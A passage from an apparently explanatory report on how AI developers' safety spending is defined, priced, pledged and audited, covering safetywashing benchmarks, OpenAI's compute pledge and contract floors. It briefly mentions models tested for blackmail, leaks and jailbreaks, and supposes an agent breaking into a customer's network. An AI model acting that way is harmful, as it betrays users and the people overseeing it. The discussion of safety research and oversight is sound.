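The order is debatable, and two projects under the same heading can differ a lot. Commercial use doesn't make the work less protective. A criminal who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so good security prevents harm even if the company bought it to keep out competitors. But high spending on security or human feedback is weak evidence that a company will give up profit for safety.

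Even one organisation can define safety work in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices. Its survey of developers gives training from human feedback as an example of "immediate product safety". Its count of technical safety papers uses a narrower definition, which includes only research relevant to extreme risks and excludes work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

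A company could avoid these arguments by counting the cost of whatever its safety teams do. That is easy to administer, but the total then depends on how the company organises its teams. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that people often treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. They propose detecting it by checking whether a safety benchmark (a standard test of a safety property) measures anything other than general ability.

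The study combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. The score is the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation. The study then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. The study treated anything below 40 percent as low.

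| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA), used in research on supervising advanced models | 77.7% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
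| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, then report the cost as safety spending. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any total that includes all training from human feedback, since scores on human preference benchmarks also rise with capability. Work on resisting jailbreaks or removing dangerous knowledge is much easier to justify as safety spending, because scores on its benchmarks depend less on general capability.

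The test has limits as an accounting rule. It applies to benchmarks rather than budgets, and it doesn't cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. A safety property that usually improves with capability may also improve too slowly without dedicated work. Ren and colleagues would answer that researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling up models won't solve. That is sensible advice about future spending, but it doesn't help classify money already spent.

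The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran similar comparisons on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 60 percent with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −44 percent with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8 percent with resisting jailbreaks. When the sample grew to about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks became −16 percent and the one for jailbreaks 34 percent, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change. One measure of how well models recognise harmless behaviour had a correlation of 85 percent with a knowledge test across the first nine models, but only 16 percent across 20 models.

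A company that sorted its costs by these correlations might have to reclassify a project because a competitor released a new model. The test is more useful for challenging a company's claims. If a developer counts a project as safety spending because it raised a benchmark score, a sceptic can ask whether a more capable model would have got the same score without the project.

### A ledger with three totals

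Suppose the example company publishes its costs in three lines instead of choosing one definition.

| Line | Amount | Running total | Share of the $10 billion budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and interpretability | $250 million | $250 million | 2.5% |
| Dangerous-capability tests, misuse safeguards and security | $350 million | $600 million | 6% |
| Product training that also reduces harmful output | $900 million | $1.5 billion | 15% |

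The company could truthfully announce that it spends 2.5, 6 or 15 percent of its research and development budget on safety. The 2.5 percent total would suit a donor who wants to know how much research a developer already pays for. It leaves out dangerous-capability tests because testing a model for a known danger is a different activity from finding out how to control it, even though the tests serve the product less than most alignment research does. The 6 percent total covers work that exists mainly to prevent harm. The 15 percent total includes training that the company would need to do to have a product.

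Comparing developers by a single percentage can therefore mislead badly. A rival with the same budget might report 10 percent, counting $50 million for alignment and interpretability, $150 million for tests, safeguards and security, and $800 million for product training. It would look more committed than the example company, which reports 6 percent, but the rival's figure would be 2 percent if it also left out product training. The example company could also raise its own total by 150 percent in a year by including product training, without hiring anyone.

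Part of the $900 million could arguably count as safety spending. If 30 percent of the rated examples concern harmful requests, the company could count 30 percent of the cost, or $270 million, which would bring the total to $870 million. Or it could estimate what the training would have cost without those examples. If that estimate is $840 million, only the extra $60 million counts, and the total is $660 million. The extra cost is the better figure, because the company would have paid the other $840 million anyway. But it is harder to check, because it depends on the estimated cost of a training run that never happened.

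The budget used to calculate the percentage also needs a boundary. The example company's $600 million of safety spending all falls within research and development, but a real developer might count the filters that check customers' requests as a cost of serving customers. If the example company spent another $100 million on such filters and added it to its safety total, but still divided by the research budget, its share would rise to 7 percent. It should either leave the filters out or add the cost of serving customers to the budget.

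Anyone adding up safety spending also has to specify which organisations the total covers. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers how they planned to keep advanced AI under control, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. However, the money is for curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", which includes safety research, testing and industry standards. Adding the $1 billion to OpenAI's own safety spending would combine the spending of two organisations and include an unknown amount of medical research.

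### Staff, overhead and AI agents

Even with an agreed definition, safety work shares some costs with other work. Suppose the example company has 320 people on its safety teams, at an average cost of $750,000 each. Counting by team gives $240 million. But those people spend a quarter of their time, worth $60 million, helping with product launches, while 1,000 engineers on other teams, at the same average cost, spend 5 percent of theirs, worth $37.5 million, on safety reviews. Counting by time gives $217.5 million.

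Either rule is defensible. The Future of Life Institute's survey uses the simpler one, asking developers to count each technical employee once, by primary team. The mistake to look for is adding the other teams' hours without subtracting the safety teams' product work, which mixes the two rules and would give $277.5 million.

Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, and US companies generally record those awards at their value on the day they grant them. If the share price doubles and a company keeps granting the same number of shares, its reported safety spending will rise even though the same people are doing the same work. A ledger that lists cash pay and share awards separately would show how much of the increase came from share awards.

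Overhead includes offices, recruiters and senior managers. If the research side of the company has $500 million of overhead and the safety teams make up 8 percent of its staff, dividing the overhead by headcount assigns them $40 million. If they use 3.3 percent of the computing, dividing it by computing use assigns them about $17 million. This difference is small compared with the effect of how safety spending is defined, but the company should keep to one rule. Otherwise it could hide a cut in safety research by switching to a rule that assigns more overhead to safety.

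AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will make spending harder to interpret. In its safety policy, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, Anthropic expects AI systems to be "responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". An agent has no salary, so its cost is mostly computing. If agents replaced 100 safety researchers with a combined payroll of $75 million and used $20 million of computing, total safety spending would fall by $55 million, although the company would get the same work done.

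The company might instead value the agents' work at the price customers pay. At a gross margin of 85 percent, the figure Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic, computing that costs $20 million to provide would sell for about $133 million. Safety spending would then appear to rise by $58 million. The same choice affects gifts of computing to outsiders. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in free credits for its models, and Anthropic usually gives safety researchers the same amount. At that margin, each $1,000 gift would cost the developer about $150.

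OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reviews the work of its internal coding agents in all standard deployments. This is plausibly safety spending, but the review also protects the company's code, and its cost will probably grow as the agents write more code. A developer could report rapidly rising safety spending simply because it was automating its product teams, so supervision of agents should have its own line in the ledger.

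### The price of computing

Safety experiments share chips with other work, so someone has to put a price on the computing they use. Suppose the example company's safety teams use 80 million chip-hours a year. At a long-term contract price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $200 million, the figure already included in the company's $600 million safety budget. At a short-term price, which might be $3.50, it would cost $280 million. If customers would have paid $8 per chip-hour, the company gave up $640 million in revenue, more than its entire safety budget.

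The effect on the percentage depends on whether the company applies the new price only to safety or to all its research. The table assumes that computing, at the contract price, accounts for $6 billion of the $10 billion budget.

| Price per chip-hour | Safety spending | Share if only safety computing is repriced | Share if all research computing is repriced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term contract, $2.50 | $600 million | 6% | 6% |
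| Short-term, $3.50 | $680 million | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Forgone revenue, $8 | $1.04 billion | 10.4% | 4.5% |

A higher price for computing raises the company's safety figure in the third column. It lowers the share in the fourth, because computing makes up a third of safety spending but 60 percent of the whole research budget. A developer that published the 10.4 percent figure would be dividing safety costs calculated at one computing price by a budget calculated at another.

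The contract price is usually best for a published total, because a checker can compare it with invoices and the accounts. If a company buys under several contracts, it can charge every team the average price. The short-term price makes sense if the company rented extra chips specifically for a safety project. Otherwise the safety teams should pay the same rate as everyone else.

Forgone revenue doesn't belong in a total of spending, because nobody pays it. Counting it also means assuming that the company could have sold every hour at $8. Chips that would otherwise have sat idle would have earned nothing, and serving paying customers brings other costs. Forgone revenue is still an opportunity cost, so it matters to a manager deciding who gets scarce chips, and it can show how much a company was willing to sacrifice.

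Outsiders can rarely work out the contract price. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of bigger totals. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has a published monthly price, but converting it to a price per chip-hour requires knowing how many chips it covers and how many hours they run. The contract lasts until May 2029, but either side can cancel it, so calling it long-term is also a judgment.

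Publishing chip-hours alongside dollars would avoid much of this trouble. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to its safety researchers was for a share of computing rather than money. But a company would still have to say whether it was counting the hours reserved for safety teams or the hours they used, because managers could borrow reserved chips for a product launch and only the usage log would show it.

### What outsiders can observe

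No developer has to publish a ledger like this, so outsiders look for substitutes, and the most direct is to ask the developers. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine developers in April 2026, and five answered. The survey asked roughly how many full-time technical staff were on each team that mainly does safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety.

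Even an accurate headcount would leave most of the safety budget unknown. An outsider who managed to count the example company's 320 safety staff and knew their average cost would get $240 million, or 40 percent of the real total. The rest is computing and outside payments. Multiplying the payroll by a standard ratio wouldn't help much, because a team that trains models for its experiments needs far more computing than one that writes threat assessments.

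Publications are easier to count. The institute's list builds on one by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, and extends it from July 2025 to May 2026. These are its totals for the three developers with the most papers.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
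| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

These numbers count only research that the companies finished and chose to publish. OpenAI's count rose sixfold from 2023 to 2024, but that doesn't show that its safety budget did the same, because one paper might take one person a few weeks and another a large team and thousands of chips. Z.ai has no papers on the list, yet it reported a safety team. The counts also leave out security work, which companies have good reason not to publish.

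For the index, seven experts grade developers on 37 indicators, none of which is total safety spending. The indicators include published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and results on safety benchmarks. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

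Anthropic scored 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, the highest of the nine. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, it had scored 2.64. Its computing bill nearly quadrupled over roughly the same period, so its safety spending may have grown a great deal while its score stayed almost the same. (The indicators and some of the graders changed between editions, so small differences in score mean little anyway.)

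Any estimate should leave out some published figures until someone confirms them. The 2026 index lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers, but the link beside the figure leads to what appears to be a third party's grant directory, not to Google. There appears to be no recent independent estimate of a leading developer's total safety budget that explains its method. A reader can't tell whether "5 percent on safety" is higher or lower than the example company's 6 percent without knowing the definition of safety spending and the price of computing used to calculate it.

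Developers may also be telling outsiders less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics evaluate AI models, cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose.

### Spending and results

Even perfect accounts would measure only what a company spends on safety work, not whether the work succeeds. The example company could spend $50 million on a method that fails and $500,000 on one that works. If computing gets cheaper, its safety spending can fall while its researchers run more experiments. If its models become more dangerous faster than its safeguards improve, it could double its safety budget and still release a riskier product. The WMDP results suggest this could happen, since more capable models correctly answer more questions about knowledge useful for building weapons.

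Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much a given amount of safety spending reduces risk. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, but it found no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or choosing the right safeguards. Without such methods, a regulator can't say whether $600 million is enough.

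Measuring results directly is difficult too. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks. On R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, the same model recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. Of the 21 models with valid results on R-Judge, five had a lower main score than a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have had.

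The same study offers some evidence that developers' choices matter. Models from different developers differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks and avoided blackmail and leaks, even after adjustment for capability. Higher safety spending might explain some of the difference, but so might better methods or a greater tendency to refuse requests. The study covered only a few models from each developer and had no budget data to compare them with.

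Bad results can also cause high spending. Suppose one of the example company's agents breaks into a customer's network in March, and the company spends an extra $200 million on investigations and new safeguards by December. Its safety spending for the year rises from 6 to 8 percent of the research budget, and an investor who ranks developers by that percentage would rank it higher.

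## Pledges and contract terms that fix a level of spending

A developer can make it unnecessary to trace funds by promising a minimum for its total safety effort, wherever the money comes from. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, pledging computing power instead of dollars.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

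The pledge is for a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so the promised amount doesn't grow when the company buys more chips. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it had secured by then, or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received.

The four-year period is harder to interpret. A developer might have 100 million chip-hours a year when it makes the same pledge, and then triple its capacity every year. The table shows how many million chip-hours would go to safety under each of four readings of the pledge.

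| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the original capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the original capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% of all capacity every year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

The bottom row doesn't fit the words "to date". But the South China Morning Post left those words out when it reported the pledge, so its readers could easily have expected the 800. Even on the generous reading in the top row, the safety work would get only 0.7 percent of the developer's computing by the fourth year.

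A broad range of work was also eligible. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", including teams that would carry the methods through to deployment. It said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. That existing work could in principle be a useful baseline, but OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it used.

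The post sets no reporting dates or penalty and names nobody who could demand the computing power. It was partly a job advertisement, and researchers who joined because of it may have had the most reason to feel let down.

### What Fortune found, and what came later

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) draws on accounts from about six people familiar with the team's work. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its computing came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets.

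One of the six told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Five sources said the team's access to computing got worse after November 2023, when its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing from the start.

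OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, had resigned and written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him in a public reply, said OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work, and emphasized rigorous testing of models in development. They gave no figure for computing.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but several gave consistent accounts, and Leike's public complaint supports them. The reporting is strong evidence that the team didn't get what it had been led to expect, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because other teams' work could count and most of the computing could have come in the last year. Goldman (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into broader research efforts. That made this defence harder to check, because it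 left no single team whose computing anyone could measure. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still say it has time.

A more precise figure came out in 2026, when Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent of computing, on the oldest hardware. The summary doesn't make clear which total this is a percentage of. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled since the pledge, 2 percent of the new total would be 6 percent of the original base, enough to satisfy the 5-percent-a-year reading. The hardware also matters, since an hour on an old chip supports less research than an hour on a new one.

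The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 might have produced sworn testimony on how much OpenAI spent on safety, but press coverage doesn't appear to contain a figure. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former employee, that OpenAI dissolved her AGI Readiness team and that the Superalignment team was to be dissolved too. She dated this to the end of 2024, though Fortune had reported Superalignment's end in May 2024. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), the judge had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so they had little reason to go through the safety teams' budgets. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the case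 ended without a ruling on the merits.

Almost everything the public knows about how OpenAI carried out the pledge therefore comes from current and former employees, who take a risk by talking. Some of Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested equity of people who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the agreements. In October 2026, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that their firing would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If a pledge came with a yearly report, the public would rely less on employees willing to take that risk.

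### One third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a larger demand in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lags far behind work on making models more capable, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

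One third of the example company's $10 billion budget is about $3.3 billion, more than five times the $600 million it plans to spend. Even the company's broadest count of safety work, which includes product training, reaches only 15 percent of the budget. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the proposal uses a base that grows with the company, so safety research wouldn't become a tiny share of the budget if the company grew quickly.

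The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has shown that spending this much would make advanced AI safe. A company might also struggle to hire enough good researchers to spend an extra $2.7 billion on safety in one year, and it would be tempted to meet much of the target by relabelling existing projects as safety work. Raising the required share by a few percentage points a year would reduce that temptation.

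A company can also raise the ratio by cutting its other research. The example company could reach one third by raising safety spending to $4.7 billion while keeping other research at $9.4 billion, or by leaving safety at $600 million and cutting other research to $1.2 billion. Some supporters of the proposal might be happy with either. They would be less happy if the company counted its training runs as a product cost instead of research, which would raise the percentage without changing any of the work.

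### A floor that an outsider could check

A *spending floor* is a promised minimum for total safety spending, as an amount or as a share of a stated budget. It can be checked only if it specifies in advance the points that OpenAI's pledge left open.

Suppose an investor offers the example company $400 million a year for four years and wants all of it to increase spending on safety research. The company already plans to spend $600 million a year on that research, so the minimum for the first year should be $1 billion, or about 9.6 percent of a research budget that has grown to $10.4 billion. The contract might read as follows.

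| Element | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | Alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability tests, misuse safeguards and security, as listed in a schedule of projects. Product training doesn't count. |
| Denominator | Research and development expense in the company's audited accounts. |
| Period | Each of four financial years, judged separately. Spending above the floor in one year doesn't count towards the next. |
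| Baseline | The $600 million in the budget that the board approved before talks with the investor began. The floor is the larger of $1 billion and 9.6 percent of the denominator. |
| Reporting | Within 120 days of the year's end, dollars and chip-hours for each type of work, with every change of classification listed and an independent practitioner's conclusion attached. |
| Remedy | The company gives any shortfall, plus a tenth, to a named independent research charity within 90 days. A trustee can sue if it doesn't. |

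The floor deals with fungibility because it covers everything the company spends on safety, whether the money is its own or the investor's, so nobody has to trace the investor's dollars. In the earlier model, a company with only an earmark would spend $624 million in total, $376 million short of the floor.

The commitment needs both a dollar amount and a percentage because the research budget can change. If the budget doubled to $20 billion, the company would choose to spend $1.2 billion on safety anyway, so a $1 billion floor would have no effect, but a 9.6 percent floor would require $1.92 billion. If the budget halved to $5 billion, the percentage alone would let safety spending fall to $480 million. A cautious finance director would probably ask for a lower dollar floor in that case, perhaps one that could fall by a fifth each year.

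Contract wording can't fully solve the baseline problem. The floor adds $400 million only if the company would otherwise have spent $600 million. If its managers had privately planned to spend $1.1 billion, they could accept the investor's money and meet the floor without changing their plans. The investor can ask for a board-approved budget dated before the talks, but a company that expects such talks can approve a low budget first.

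Courts in the United States may refuse to enforce a contractual sum that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, and they could see the remedy's extra tenth as a punishment. A safer draft would let the company comply either by spending the money itself or by donating the difference.

### How to meet the floor by relabelling

The example company could find the $400 million it needs without funding any new experiments. It could relabel $400 million of the $900 million it spends on product training as "alignment", because that training also reduces harmful output. It could transfer 533 engineers, who cost $750,000 each, to teams with "safety" in their names and leave them doing the same jobs. Or it could raise the internal price of a chip-hour from $2.50 to $7.50, which would add $400 million for the 80 million chip-hours its safety teams already use.

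The contract can block the simplest ways to inflate reported spending by fixing, at signing, the list of work that counts and the price assigned to computing. It should also require the company to recalculate the baseline whenever it changes a definition. If a new definition adds $400 million to this year's total and would have added $380 million to the baseline year, the floor rises by $380 million and the company gains only $20 million from the change.

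Real changes in how developers work are harder to handle. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to computing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring added 20 percent to all of a company's computing, it would make up a sixth of the new total. A company with a safety floor of 20 percent of its computing would then have met most of it before giving any computing to alignment research. The monitoring may well be valuable, and a floor meant to cover all safety work should count it. But a floor meant to pay for research into unsolved problems should include a separate minimum for that research.

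However a pledge or contract is worded, a project counted as safety spending can drift into other work. An interpretability team that starts the year studying deception in models might spend the autumn finding out why a coding product fails, while the project's name and cost code stay the same. Detecting the change requires a reviewer who can understand the team's work as well as check its invoices.

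### Maintenance of effort, matching and staged payments

Governments have long experience with recipients who use grant money to replace their own spending. A *maintenance-of-effort* term makes a grant conditional on the recipient keeping up its own spending. Under the US Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school district generally can't spend less of its own money on special education than it did the year before, with exceptions for events such as a fall in the number of pupils who need the services. For its main grants to schools with many poor pupils, Congress requires only 90 percent of the previous year's spending.

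One part of the special education rule is worth copying. If a district falls short in one year, its target for the next year is still the amount it should have spent. Otherwise a single bad year would permanently reduce what it owed.

For the example company, the equivalent term would require it to spend at least $600 million of its own money on safety in addition to the investor's $400 million. In the first year, this totals $1 billion, the same as the floor. But a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of a fast-growing developer's spending, so the term would have to require the company to maintain the share it spends on safety, which would make it a percentage floor.

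*Matched funding* requires the recipient to add its own money to the funder's. The dollar-for-dollar match considered earlier brings the example company's annual safety spending to only $800 million, because money it already planned to spend counts toward the match. If the match has to be new money on top of last year's $600 million, the total is $1.4 billion, which is $600 million a year more.

*Staged payments* let the funder withhold money if the company underspends. Suppose the investor pays $400 million at the start of each of four years, but stops if the company missed the previous year's floor. If the company cut its own contribution in the first year, it would free $376 million for other research but lose at least the next $400 million, so it has a reason to comply. That reason disappears in the fourth year, once the last payment has been made. Paying each instalment after the year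 ends and the report is in would fix this, but only a developer with plenty of cash could afford to wait.

Staged funding has a precedent in the AI industry. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic have a similar structure, and that structure would also work with a target for safety spending.

### Interest that depends on a target

A *sustainability-linked* bond or loan is the closest fit to how developers raise money. The borrower can spend the proceeds on anything, but the interest rate rises if the borrower misses a stated target, such as a cut in emissions. A developer could raise money for general corporate purposes this way and still accept a target for safety spending.

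The usual penalty is too small for this to work. A common rate increase is 0.25 percentage points, or $2.5 million a year on a $1 billion loan. If the example company had promised to spend $600 million on safety and spent $500 million, it would save $100 million, 40 times the yearly penalty. Even over five years, the higher rate would cost $12.5 million. The rate would have to rise by 10 percentage points to cancel out the saving within a year.

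Another problem is that the penalty goes to the lenders. They collect an extra $2.5 million when the company cuts safety spending, so they have no financial reason to complain. A better contract would send the money to safety research outside the company.

Enel, the Italian energy company that sold the first sustainability-linked bond in 2019, later missed a target to cut the direct emissions from its electricity generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023. It reported 160 grams. Enel had run its coal plants more than planned during Europe's gas crisis. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points.

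The contract worked as written, and investors were owed more interest because Enel's published emissions exceeded the target in the bond's terms. They didn't have to prove bad faith or a loss. OpenAI's pledge gave no one a comparable way to enforce it. But a quarter-point increase in interest was never likely to decide whether a power company burned coal in an energy crisis, and a penalty of that size is just as unlikely to decide who gets scarce chips before a product launch. A single missed target also can't show whether Enel's emissions would have been higher without the bonds.

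Research on the wider market for sustainability-linked bonds gives more reasons for caution. Kölbel and Lambillon found in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022) that some issuers saved more from the lower interest investors accepted at the start than they would lose by missing the target. Ul Haq and Doumbia point out in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022) that issuers can shrink the penalty by setting a late target date, which leaves few years of higher interest, or by keeping the right to repay the bond early.

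An emissions target is at least based on a physical quantity that people outside the company helped define. But a developer that defined safety spending itself could avoid even the $2.5 million by relabelling other spending as safety.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A funder can also ask for a say in how the organisation is run instead of setting spending terms. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. OpenAI had approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

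Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where promising work existed. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what its money paid for.

That trade was sensible in some ways. An earmark would have raised all the problems of fungibility, while a director can object when managers propose to cut a safety team. Directors can also generally see budgets that outsiders can't, so Karnofsky could probably learn more about OpenAI's safety spending than any bondholder could from an allocation report.

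But the published description of the grant mentions no baseline for safety spending and no yearly statement of it, so it gave Open Philanthropy no minimum to enforce and no figure to check. Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. It could answer the first question, which concerns additionality, only by judgement, and its donors and the public had to rely on that judgement. The grant page also discloses that Karnofsky had close ties to the people he would be judging. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

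A board seat gives its holder influence only until they leave the board. Karnofsky left in 2021, two years before the computing pledge, and the grant included no spending term that a successor or a court could apply.

Musk, the main funder of OpenAI's early years, found that unrestricted gifts are also a weak basis for a lawsuit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued in closing that no evidence showed he had put restrictions on his donations. The court never ruled on that argument, but a donor with a written spending term wouldn't have had to answer it.

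### Who could obtain such terms

In 2017 Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was roughly a third of what OpenAI spent, and it bought a board seat. By May 2026 OPB put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy's full $30 million would have been less than 0.004 percent of that, and a donor who offered that amount in return for a spending floor would be unlikely to get a meeting.

Ordinary investors are no better placed to demand a safety covenant. Anthropic raised the price of its shares above the advertised range in November 2026 and still sold more of them than it had planned, so a buyer who insisted on a covenant would have lost her place to someone who didn't. Lenders can't secure one by offering a lower interest rate either. To compensate the example company for an extra $100 million a year of safety spending, the lender of $1 billion would have to cut the rate by 10 percentage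 points, which would probably make it negative.

The parties with leverage over a developer are those that control something it can't easily replace. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing are the obvious example, especially when they are also large shareholders. They could ask for a minimum level of safety spending, but they earn money when developers buy more computing and release more products, and several of them build competing models.

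Governments have leverage when a company needs their consent. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion to a new corporate structure, and they obtained commitments about how its board would oversee safety. The published terms don't include a minimum for safety spending. A government could ask for one the next time it approves a merger, signs a large contract or subsidises a power plant. It could also set a minimum by law, which would bind every developer and remove the worry that a careful company would fall behind its competitors.

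Researchers may have more bargaining power than most of the financiers. OpenAI made its computing pledge when it was trying to recruit researchers, and Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing at the company to win arguments about computing. A group of sought-after researchers could ask for employment contracts that guarantee them a number of chip-hours and the right to publish how many they received. They would need to negotiate these terms before joining, because they have less bargaining power once they hold unvested shares and the company has announced their names.

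A developer could also offer a floor without being asked. If the example company intends to spend 6 percent of its research budget on safety, a binding floor of 5 percent would require little beyond paperwork and some loss of flexibility. It wouldn't add to planned spending, but it would stop managers from quietly cutting safety below 5 percent in a bad year. A company that declines to offer a floor might have good reasons, such as uncertainty about what its safety teams will need in three years. Investors could still ask for those reasons, and a developer that advertises its commitment to safety should be able to give them.

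## Who can check the books, and how

A promise about total safety spending is worth little unless someone outside the company can confirm the total. Listed companies in the United States already pay an independent auditor to check their accounts, but the audit doesn't cover a figure for safety spending unless someone asks the auditor to check it.

### What a financial audit confirms

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole present its finances fairly. For research and development, the auditor tests whether the costs are real, fall in the right year, and belong under research rather than another heading, such as the cost of serving customers. At the example company, these tests support the $10 billion total for research and development. If managers move $100 million from product research to safety in an internal ledger, that total stays the same, so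 the auditor has no reason to notice.

Auditors also accept errors too small to influence investors. If the example company's auditor sets the limit for such errors at $100 million, an error of that size would be 1 percent of the research expense but a sixth of the safety spending.

The company might print its safety figure in a part of its annual report outside the accounts. The auditor reads those pages for conflicts with the accounts but doesn't test every number in them. If the accounts show a research total of $10 billion, a claim of $60 million, $600 million or $3 billion for safety wouldn't conflict with it.

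### Agreed-upon procedures and assurance

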